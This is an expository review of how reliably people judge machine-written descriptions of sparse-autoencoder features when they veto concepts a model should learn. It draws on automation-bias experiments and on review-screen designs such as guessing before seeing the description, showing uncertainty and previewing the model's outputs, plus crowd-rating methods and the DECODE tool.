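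Experience somewhat protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

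| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right, and the differences between them showed only when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. The rate of wrong suggestions in this experiment was artificial, so the figures don't predict how often a real product would mislead anyone.

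*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a newer experiment that also found an effect of training. It compared radiologists at two stages of specialist training, using written cases of possible breast cancer. The effect was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. At that ratio, if half of the less trained doctors made a particular mistake, about 8% of the more trained doctors would make it. But only 20 doctors took part, so the real effect could be much smaller.

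Other evidence is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures automation bias by how often pathologists abandon a correct judgment after receiving wrong advice. It describes earlier research as inconclusive on whether inexperience consistently makes the bias worse, and as similarly divided on time pressure. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by how well they did a task alone. They found no systematic difference between the top and bottom thirds in how well they told right advice from wrong or how readily they accepted advice.

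One possible reason is that a radiologist with years of experience reading mammograms can reach an answer without the AI, while the top third of a group of crowd workers may be only slightly better than the rest at a task that none of them has studied.

Expertise may give people less protection against accepting wrong feature descriptions. A doctor who recognizes a dangerous concept still could not tell from the description whether the feature represents it. In Wu's study, people with machine-learning training judged words much as crowd workers did.

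### What this suggests for feature descriptions

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers believe wrong feature descriptions. What follows is inference from the experiments on other kinds of advice.

Reviewers probably rely too much on descriptions, more so than most participants in those experiments relied on the AI, because they have no answer of their own. Someone who disagrees with an AI about a skin lesion or a film review has at least looked at the lesion or read the review, but a reviewer usually first learns about a feature from its description. In this respect, reviewers are more like the people judging fake hotel reviews than the people identifying birds.

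Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. Bansal's participants found out after every review, which may be how they came to distrust the AI on books. A reviewer who believes a wrong description may see no sign of the mistake until the model has finished training, if at all, and by then the effects of that decision are mixed with those of many others. So a reviewer could go through hundreds of descriptions without learning which kinds to doubt.

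A feature description is typically a short phrase such as "plural nouns", with no indication of the explainer's confidence. Readers respond to expressions of doubt, so without them the wording gives little help in judging whether the description is right. Evidence from Steyvers and colleagues suggests that people should trust a short description somewhat less than a long explanation. The several paragraphs that a natural language autoencoder writes could therefore be riskier for a lay reader, especially as their details are often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse.

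Descriptions are also slow to check. Believing one takes a second or two, while testing it means reading a set of passages and looking for what they have in common. Even then, a description that is too narrow may fit every passage on the screen if these are only the feature's strongest examples, because the weaker examples it fails to cover aren't shown.

Showing reviewers more evidence could make them more likely to accept a wrong description if the evidence all comes from the same source. A reviewer might see a description, a high detection score and a matching summary of the whole group, and count these as three independent reasons to believe the description. But the explainer and the scorer may have worked from similar passages, and the summary may only repeat the description. Mishra's participants were swayed by agreement that carried no information.

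Reviewers also face a different question from the people in the experiments, who decided whether the AI's answer was right. A reviewer decides whether a concept is desirable, and can only accept or veto it, with no way to report that the description is wrong. They may think hard about whether a model should flatter its users without considering whether the feature has anything to do with flattery. Reviewers may also make errors of omission, since after working through a long list they could easily assume that it covers everything the model will learn.

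In the stricter of the two audits described earlier, about half of the descriptions of features with a recognizable pattern were wrong. If reviewers were like Reviewer A in the table, they would believe 45 right descriptions and 35 wrong ones out of every 100. By this rough calculation, about 44% of the descriptions they believed would be wrong, only slightly less than the 50% they started with.

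Real reviewers might do better or worse than this. A feature description doesn't recommend a decision, so it may put less pressure on people than an AI system that tells them what to choose. People who dislike AI may doubt every description and reject good ones along with bad ones. Some mistakes would be easy to catch, such as a description that mentions cooking for a feature whose examples are all about football. If most wrong descriptions were like that, the book review results would be a better guide than the mammogram results.

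## Screen designs that help people catch wrong descriptions

A review screen can show reviewers passages that activate a feature and have them guess what the feature stands for before they see its description. It can also show how uncertain the description is, limit the number of concepts, preview the model's answers and include an "I cannot tell" button.

For SAE features, researchers have measured how accurately people use passages and descriptions, but not much else. The evidence on having people guess first, showing uncertainty and keeping lists short comes from other tasks, such as choosing healthier meals or answering trivia questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether previews or an "I cannot tell" button help people catch wrong descriptions.

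### What existing tools show

Neuronpedia, the public database of features, provides a description of each feature and sample passages at several levels of activity. For the Gemma 2 features used in *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), it had recorded activity on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each. Each description is based only on the passages with the strongest activity, so the database may already contain evidence against it in passages with weaker activity.

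Li and colleagues built a larger tool on this data. The user types a concept, such as "superhero", and the tool finds features whose descriptions are close in meaning. The user can then read passages, type new sentences to see whether a feature responds, and turn the feature up or down while the model writes. Because the search relies on descriptions, a flattery feature described as "punctuation" would not turn up in a search for flattery. The user can partly get around this by selecting a word in a sentence and asking which other features are active on it.

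Twelve students tried the tool. They spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. They liked it, with average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 on all ten questions. But Li and colleagues report only these ratings and interview comments, so it isn't clear how many students found a suitable feature or noticed a wrong description. All twelve studied computer science and had taken part in research on language models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices might have difficulties the study missed.

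The Dolci screen also has a view that starts from a concept in the answers instead of a kind of prompt. The user picks a concept, such as discussion of Judaism and Christianity, and sees which parts of the dataset favor or disfavor it. Both views have maps of the groups, machine-written summaries and a ranked list of the strongest associations. Bhalla and colleagues rank the associations by how strongly the preference data favors or disfavors a concept, regardless of whether the summary is right. A reviewer could easily mistake a high rank for a sign that the summary is reliable.

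### Guessing before seeing the description

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must stop and think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of showing AI suggestions to 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognize the ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. The table shows how often people picked the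 right ingredient to remove.

| Help from the AI | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite a wrong suggestion, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It also made almost no difference to accuracy overall, which suggests that people rejected more of the good suggestions too. If $A$ is accuracy on all questions and $W$ is accuracy when the AI was wrong, then accuracy when it was right is roughly

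$$R = \frac{A - 0.25\,W}{0.75}$$

This gives 72% without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore lost about 5 points when the AI was right, compared with the 19 it gained when the AI was wrong. At those rates, forcing helps overall if more than about a fifth of the suggestions are wrong. The share of wrong feature descriptions is probably higher than that, since 38% failed in the milder of the two audits described earlier, but the rates for meals may not carry over to features.

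People rated the forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A developer who chose a review screen by asking reviewers which they preferred could therefore end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in the trait improved from 2% to 11% on the full decision, which included choosing a good replacement, while the others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at spotting the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Spotting the ingredient is closer to noticing that a description is wrong, so the groups'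 difference on the full decision may matter less for feature review.

Later results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), none of three forcing designs tested with 373 people reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, delaying the AI's advice until people had worked on the task themselves did not significantly improve their accuracy. People who could request advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether the advice was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. A button that reveals the description may therefore be a poor choice, since reviewers would press it on the features they understood least.

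Asking for a guess first seems more promising for features, because it gives reviewers their own answer to compare with the description. For example, a reviewer could read passages with the active words marked, write a short phrase describing the feature, and then see the generated description and say whether the two agree. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that guessing first is better than waiting.

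### Whether people can do without the description

A guess is only useful if people can see the pattern in the passages. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this at EleutherAI with 56 features from a small language model. Each question had five passages of 32 tokens, four that activated the feature and one that did not. The tester had to find the odd one out without seeing a description.

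The testers were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on about one in seven. So people can often recognize a feature from passages alone, but for a substantial minority of features they hardly can. The testers were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know far more about SAE features than a non-expert reviewer would, so their accuracy is best treated as an upper estimate.

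Paulo and Belrose also divided each feature's activity into ten bands by strength and drew the four active passages in each question from the same band. Accuracy averaged 78% for the strongest bands and fell as activity weakened, though it stayed well above chance. For the features that were easiest overall, accuracy stayed above 75% even when their activity was weakest.

In a further test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different band of activation strength. When four passages came from the strongest band and one from the weakest, a language model picked out the odd one 51% of the time. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the model should have done no better than chance, which is 20%. A reviewer who has seen only the strongest passages may therefore misunderstand what the feature responds to in weaker ones.

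The odd passage in these questions activated other features, but nobody had chosen it to resemble the passages that activated the feature being tested. He et al. tested this harder case by giving three people a description and two passages with similar meanings, only one of which strongly activated the feature. With the best descriptions, people picked the right passage for an average of 43.67 features out of 50, or 87%.

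The two scores are closer than they look, because choosing between two passages is much easier than choosing among five. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, 65% with five options corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.5, and 87% with two options to about 1.6. So people with four examples and no description did about as well as people with a good description and no examples. The comparison is rough because the people, models and passages all differed. A proper test would give the same people the same features with examples, a description or both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends a similar test, in which people predict a model's behavior with and without an explanation.

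Removing the description wouldn't necessarily make people more careful. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that showing people an explanation without a recommendation led to more overreliance than other kinds of help. Marked words in a passage might have a similar effect by suggesting an answer without stating it. In the same study, people low in need for cognition learned more when the system mostly gave them explanations alone. Some reviewers might therefore make more mistakes at first but improve over a long session.

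### Weak activity and near misses

*ConceptViz* describes a case in which a single passage exposed a mistaken description. A user was examining a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The words the feature promoted and most of its passages fitted this description, but one passage with high activity was about a factory. The feature was mainly responding to the word "plant", in either sense.

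The user found this passage with a chart that ranks passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how close they are in meaning to the description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. A passage with high activation and low similarity suggests the description leaves something out, while one with low activation and high similarity suggests it covers too much. The chart measures similarity with an embedding model, and embedding scores agreed only weakly with human ratings in the study of scoring methods described earlier, so the chart is better for choosing which passages to read than for deciding whether a description is right.

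Weak activity can be even more revealing. Suppose a feature's description is "flattery of the user", and the screen shows these invented passages.

| Activity | Passage | Is it flattery of the user? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | What a brilliant question, you have a real gift for this | yes |
| 8.8 | Your poem is a masterpiece | yes |
| 4.1 | Good question. Start by checking the fuse | barely |
| 2.2 | I'm sorry you're going through this | no |
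| 1.9 | Thanks for the extra details | no |
| 0 | The critics called her a genius | no |

A reviewer who saw only the first two passages would believe the description and probably veto the feature. The last passage, a near miss, also seems to confirm the description, because it praises someone other than the user and the feature is inactive. The description fails only on the weaker passages, where the feature responds to ordinary courtesy and sympathy. A better description would be "friendly remarks to the user", and many people would want to keep that feature.

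The weak passages matter because there are so many of them. Suppose the feature has an activity of 9 in each of 20 flattering answers and an activity of 2 in each of 980 answers that are merely friendly. If the developer carries out the veto by subtracting the feature's activity from the reward, the flattering answers lose 20 × 9 = 180 points in total and the friendly ones lose 980 × 2 = 1,960. About 92% of the penalty would fall on answers the reviewer did not object to.

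A screen could avoid this by showing passages from every band of activity, plus some near misses. Reviewers could also write their own passages, as users of *ConceptViz* can. One user tested a feature related to heroic films and found that it responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey hero of Chinese legend. The user concluded that the feature stood for characters from entertainment franchises rather than heroes in general. Reviewers can run such tests without knowing machine learning, although thinking of good passages takes some imagination.

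### Showing doubt

People can't easily tell which answers to doubt if all of them look equally confident. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested three possible warning signs with 308 people. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with the help of a fictional AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows the results, with overall accuracy calculated as the average of participants' accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

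| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy | Rating of the justification when it was wrong (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.44 |

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why people who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed more often with the wrong answers than the right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that increased agreement with right answers and clearly reduced it with wrong ones. But people rated the justification for a wrong answer much higher when it came with an explanation than with sources alone. Without sources, they rated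 explained answers almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51).

On a review screen, passages from the training data are the closest equivalent to the sources in this experiment. Those sources were real and mostly accurate, and passages picked only for their strong activity would be less trustworthy. People also have to look at the passages, but 189 of the 308 participants in the experiment never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't, although those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Putting the passages directly on the screen, above the description, would therefore be safer than putting them behind a link.

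People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it, which happened with three answers. One explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three such explanations, the difference could partly reflect the particular questions. Still, it suggests placing the passage that fits worst right beside the description, like the factory beside "references to plants".

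The evidence for showing a confidence figure is weaker, although it seems a simpler design. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, and people did no better than with the explanation alone. Kim and colleagues note that other studies have found some ways of expressing uncertainty helpful and others not.

Confidence figures for feature descriptions may also be misleading. They are well calibrated if about 90% of the descriptions marked "90%" are right, but the most readily available number, the detection score, measures something else. The wrong description "the word 'stop'" in the earlier example had a detection score of 0.9, which a reviewer would naturally read as a 90% chance of being right. In the tests by Paulo and Belrose, detection scores also had a correlation of only 0.50 with how well people could find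 the odd passage, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between features. Fuzzing scores did better, at 0.69, which accounts for nearly half.

Showing reviewers an inaccurate estimate of how likely a description is to be right could be worse than showing none. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that some measures against overreliance seem to backfire because they imply that the AI is better calibrated than it is. A developer could get a more reliable estimate by checking a sample of descriptions by hand, and might then tell reviewers that 30 out of 50 descriptions with similar scores were right. With a sample of that size, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

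A general warning is easier to provide. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that people in medical scenarios adopted an AI system's biases to a lesser extent when they were warned. But showing the same warning with every description can't help a reviewer tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and may lead them to reject more of both.

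### Keeping the list short

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how people cope with longer lists of concepts. They asked 125 crowd workers, most with little knowledge of machine learning, to mark which concepts from a list, such as "bed" or "lamp", appeared in photographs. Participants also used the concepts to predict which of four scenes an image classifier would choose. One group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

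| What people saw | Concepts recognized | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. They also missed more of the concepts that were present. The concepts were mostly everyday objects in plain view, so abstract traits such as overconfidence would probably be harder to keep track of.

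Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts, based partly on participants' stated preferences. When asked to trade simplicity against how well an explanation matched the classifier, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Their recognition accuracy suggests a lower limit, since most of the decline came between 8 and 16 concepts. The study didn't test fewer than eight, so it can't show whether three or four would be better.

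People predicted the classifier's answer only slightly better with concepts than with example images, and they took longer. This is another reason for a review screen to include examples, and perhaps to show one feature at a time with several passages rather than many features with none.

If a screen shows eight features out of thousands, something still has to choose those eight.

### Previewing the model's answers

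A preview shows what the model writes with and without a concept, so it can reveal mistakes that passages can't. The feature in the earlier example was active on function words and punctuation, but it made the model more likely to write "she". No passage would have shown that effect, though a few answers written with the feature turned up probably would have. A preview can also show whether a feature promotes or suppresses a concept, which many descriptions leave out.

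In *ConceptViz*, the user examining the plant feature previewed it by having the model continue a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. The model wrote about plants when the feature was turned up, and more about the surroundings and emotions when it was turned down. So the feature did affect writing about vegetation, even though it also responded to factories. Participants gave the preview 4.58 out of 5, but one pointed out that users sometimes need several attempts to learn anything from it.

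However, turning a feature down in a finished model differs from training a model without it, which may have the side effects described earlier. Bhalla and colleagues compared answers before and after real training, but this showed the effect of the whole dataset, not of one concept. An accurate preview of a veto would require training the model both with and without the concept, which takes too much compute to do for every entry. A quick preview is therefore better evidence of whether the description is right than of what a veto would do.

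A screen that shows one answer with a concept and one without it can also mislead by chance. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers with the concept and 10% without it. The chance that only the first answer contains flattery is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. The chance that only the second does is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, and the reviewer would then get the effect backwards. In the other 74% of cases, the reviewer would see no difference. A useful preview would need to show many answers, or a count of how many contain the trait.

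The preview should also include some prompts unrelated to the behavior under review, to reveal side effects. If a reviewer is considering a veto on flattery, prompts that invite flattery will show whether the flattery goes away, but not whether the model also becomes cold towards people in distress.

### An "I cannot tell" answer

With only two buttons, a reviewer who doesn't understand a feature has to guess. This would happen often if the screen included features that even experts can't recognize from passages, such as the one in seven that Paulo and Belrose could hardly identify. The developer then couldn't tell these guesses from careful decisions.

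How sure a reviewer should be before using a veto depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the description is right, $B$ the benefit of a veto if it is right, and $H$ the harm if it is wrong. A veto is worthwhile only if $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which means

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If a wrong veto does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the reviewer should veto only when more than two-thirds sure that the description is right. In the stricter audit, about half of the descriptions of recognizable features were right, so a reviewer who sees only the description shouldn't veto at all. But accepting the concept may let the model learn something harmful, such as inventing links. When a reviewer answers "I cannot tell", the developer should therefore show them more passages or ask someone else to check, because treating the answer as acceptance would make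 it no different from accepting the concept.

Reviewers may not use the button when they need it most. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question if the AI's answer didn't satisfy them. When the AI was wrong, participants did so 65.3% of the time if it gave neither an explanation nor sources, but only 27.6% of the time if it gave an explanation. A plausible description could similarly make reviewers less likely to admit doubt, which is another reason to ask for their guess before showing them the description.

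When a reviewer is unsure, it would also help for the screen to ask why. If the description doesn't seem to fit the passages, the developer can investigate a possible error. If the wording is unclear, the explainer can rewrite it. But a reviewer may understand a feature and still be unsure whether a model should have it, and more passages won't settle that.

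## Reviewing thousands of features

Even a good screen shows a reviewer only a few concepts at a time, but a model may learn thousands. If most are harmless, a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes can still veto more harmless concepts than unwanted ones.

### Small error rates in a long list

In an invented example, a model would learn 1,000 concepts from a dataset, 50 of them unwanted, and 62% of the descriptions are correct, as in the milder audit. The reviewer vetoes 90% of the unwanted concepts that have correct descriptions and 5% of the rest, which are the harmless concepts and the unwanted ones with wrong descriptions.

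Let $N$ be the number of concepts, $u$ the share that are unwanted and $r$ the share of descriptions that are right. Let $h$ be the chance of a veto when an unwanted concept has a right description, and $f$ the chance of a veto in all other cases. Then

$$\text{caught} = N u\,[\,r h + (1-r) f\,], \qquad \text{lost} = N(1-u) f$$

The reviewer vetoes 50 × (0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.05), or about 29, of the unwanted concepts and wrongly vetoes 950 × 0.05, or 47.5, of the harmless ones. Only 38% of the vetoes are right, even though the reviewer accepts 95% of the harmless concepts. For half of the vetoes to be right, $f$ would have to fall from 5% to about 3%.

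An obvious remedy is to ask three people and veto a concept only if at least two of them object. If each person vetoes it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a majority is

$$M(p) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

This changes 5% to 0.7% and 90% to 97%. The table shows the effect of voting and of raising the share of correct descriptions to 80%.

| Reviewers | Right descriptions | Unwanted concepts caught (of 50) | Harmless concepts lost (of 950) | Vetoes that are right |
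|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 62% | 28.9 | 47.5 | 38% |
| Majority of three | 62% | 30.3 | 6.9 | 81% |
| One | 80% | 36.5 | 47.5 | 43% |
| Majority of three | 80% | 39.0 | 6.9 | 85% |

Voting removes most of the wrong vetoes but catches hardly any more of the unwanted concepts. All three reviewers read the same descriptions, which are wrong for 19 of the 50 unwanted concepts, so even a larger group would catch only about 31. Of the changes in the table, only better descriptions make much difference to the number caught.

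Real reviewers would also make some of the same mistakes as each other. A description such as "WRONG, untrue remarks" could lead all three to veto the same useful feature, so a vote would probably lose more than seven harmless concepts.

Giving each reviewer a separately written description would barely change the result of a majority vote, but it would help identify which concepts to re-examine. If errors in the three descriptions were independent, at least one reviewer would object to about 46 of the 50 unwanted concepts, compared with about 34 when all three read the same description. At least one would also object to about 135 harmless concepts, so a single objection is a good reason to re-examine a concept but not enough to reject it.

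### Choosing which examples people see

People can also check the descriptions before anyone decides what to veto. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to do this with crowd workers, for neurons in image models. Each worker sees a description and 15 images and selects the images that show the described concept. The researchers then estimate how strongly the concept's presence correlates with the neuron's activity across the whole image collection, including images where the neuron is weakly active or inactive.

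Having workers label all 50,000 images for a single description would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a mountain goat, for example, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore pick images that are likely to affect the result. Let $a$ be the neuron's activity on an image $x$, and $c$ an inexpensive image model's guess at whether the concept is present, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The chance of picking the image is

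$$q(x) = 0.8\,\frac{|a(x)\,c(x)|}{\sum_{x'}|a(x')\,c(x')|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of images. The second term gives every image some chance of selection, in case the image model has missed something. To keep this from biasing the estimate, the researchers give less weight to images that the method favors. If an image is 50 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling, it counts one-fiftieth as much. The method needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

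The saving depends on how well the image model recognizes the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, the average error fell from 68% of the true correlation to 9% for concepts that the model recognized almost perfectly. For concepts it could barely recognize, the error stayed at about 27%. The saving may vary in a similar way for text, where a language model would recognize emojis more easily than subtle flattery.

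### Combining ratings that disagree

Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that crowd workers were wrong about 23% of the time in a test with known answers. Agreement among the workers in this test was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 among three of the researchers. In the main study, agreement among workers was lower, at 0.19 and 0.27 for the two image models. Some of the descriptions contributed to the low agreement, such as one that read "Undetermined Selectivity".

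A majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. Suppose $k$ of $m$ workers say that an image shows the concept, each worker is wrong with probability $\eta$, and $b$ is the chance that the concept is present before anyone has rated the image. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is really there is

$$P = \frac{b\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{b\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-b)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

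With $b$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 23%, the probability is only 15% after two votes out of three, and 66% after three out of three. If the image model's estimate before the votes is 50%, two votes out of three raise it to 77%. This way of combining ratings needed about a third as many ratings per image as simpler methods.

The two techniques together cut the cost of checking 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. For each description, three workers rated 180 images. The researchers expected an error of 20–25% of the true correlation, which is acceptable for comparing methods across 100 neurons but rather large for judging one description.

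Even the best method's descriptions had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activity. Two recent methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because those methods use only the images that activate a neuron most, which makes the descriptions too specific.

Vetoes can be combined in the same way. In the invented case, a concept vetoed by all three reviewers is unwanted more than 99% of the time, but one vetoed by two of the three is unwanted only 53% of the time. Only about 14 concepts would get such a split decision, and they would include nearly all of the wrong vetoes. A developer could therefore avoid most of the losses by having someone investigate those concepts carefully.

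The researchers also compared crowd ratings with the image model's judgments alone. The model was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description, or as 100 human ratings combined with its own judgments. They recommend using the model alone if people can provide fewer than 100 ratings, combining the two for 100 to 1,000, and using only human ratings above that. So people's time may be better spent giving many ratings to a few important descriptions than a few ratings to every description.

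These were descriptions of what activates a neuron in an image model, and the results may not carry over to text. The researchers also warn that crowd workers may favor simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

### Diagnosing 16,384 features in two hours

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets a person inspect a small number of features and applies those judgments to the rest. They tested it on the 16,384 features of one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the user sees passages from four levels of activity and descriptions by three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each description has detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, so each feature has nine scores.

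DECODE also measures how much the explainers agree. It splits their descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A group counts fully if it includes phrases from all three explainers, half if it includes phrases from two, and not at all if it includes phrases from only one. If each explainer writes a single phrase and two of them agree, the feature scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.33. If all three agree, it scores 1.

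The user first looks for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily, then checks whether the descriptions fit, and finally diagnoses what went wrong if they don't. The table lists the five possible diagnoses and how often three experts' final results included each one.

| Diagnosis | Meaning | Source of the problem | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the passages | None | 45–51% |
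| Noisy activation | The passages share no clear pattern | SAE | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Explainer | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The descriptions miss a shared topic or tone | Explainer | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | SAE | 0.1–0.3% |

The distinction matters because a better explainer can't fix a feature that has no pattern. But some of the features that experts called noisy may be best described by their output, a type that Kim and colleagues say may need its own category.

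Incoherent splitting is hard for reviewers to notice when they look at one feature at a time. One expert found a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature, accurately described as "references to 'state'". The expert saw the problem only when comparing the two features.

DECODE chooses which features to show in three steps. It first shows typical examples of different kinds of feature and trains a simple classifier on the user's answers. It then shows the cases the classifier is least certain about. Finally, it shows cases where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. The user can then accept the classifier's diagnoses for the remaining features.

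Three interpretability researchers with one to three years of experience tried the tool after a 30-minute tutorial. They made 138, 167 and 168 judgments in about two hours each. In the second stage, they spent 45 to 56 seconds on each feature. At that speed, checking every feature by hand would take more than 200 hours.

To measure accuracy, one of the tool's developers diagnosed the 233 features that at least one expert had fully diagnosed by hand. The developer consulted Claude Opus 4.8's diagnoses and reasons but did not see the experts' answers. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the five diagnoses so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

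| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, judgments by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's diagnoses only | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert, both together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' own diagnoses were much better than those the classifier extrapolated from them. Combining experts helped mainly because it replaced the classifier's diagnoses with human ones. Every feature in the test had a diagnosis from at least one of the three experts, so the score of 0.62 doesn't show how well the combined results would do on the other 16,000 or so features. However, DECODE is designed to select difficult features for people to inspect, so the classifier may do better on the rest than it did on the tested ones.

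People were most useful for rejecting features without a pattern. The automated scores correctly classified only 10% of these features and misclassified 58% as well explained, while individual experts' results correctly classified 67–87%. But the experts' results correctly classified 55–75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the automated scores.

One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages and later had to reverse three judgments. The other two read the passages first and didn't have this problem. With only three people, the evidence is weak, but it fits the advice in the last section to have reviewers guess before they see a description.

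All three experts found the third stage the hardest, and the tool has not been tested with less experienced users. Non-experts might not need the tool if researchers could use it to prepare a more reliable menu. In the invented case, removing every concept with a wrong description from the menu would reduce the loss of harmless concepts from 47.5 to about 29. But the reviewer would still catch only about 28 unwanted concepts, because the model would learn the hidden ones anyway. To catch more, researchers would have to correct the descriptions.

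### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read thousands of descriptions, and several studies have compared such models' judgments with people's. Agreement is high on narrow questions. In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three people with high-school-level English described 30 features from example passages and predicted which new passages would activate them. GPT-5-mini did the prediction step using descriptions written by a language model, and its predictions matched the people's 97.3% of the time.

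However, when Jin and colleagues used the predictions to score the features, the average correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74. If most passages are easy, people and models will agree on nearly all of them but may still disagree on the few hard ones that determine which features score higher.

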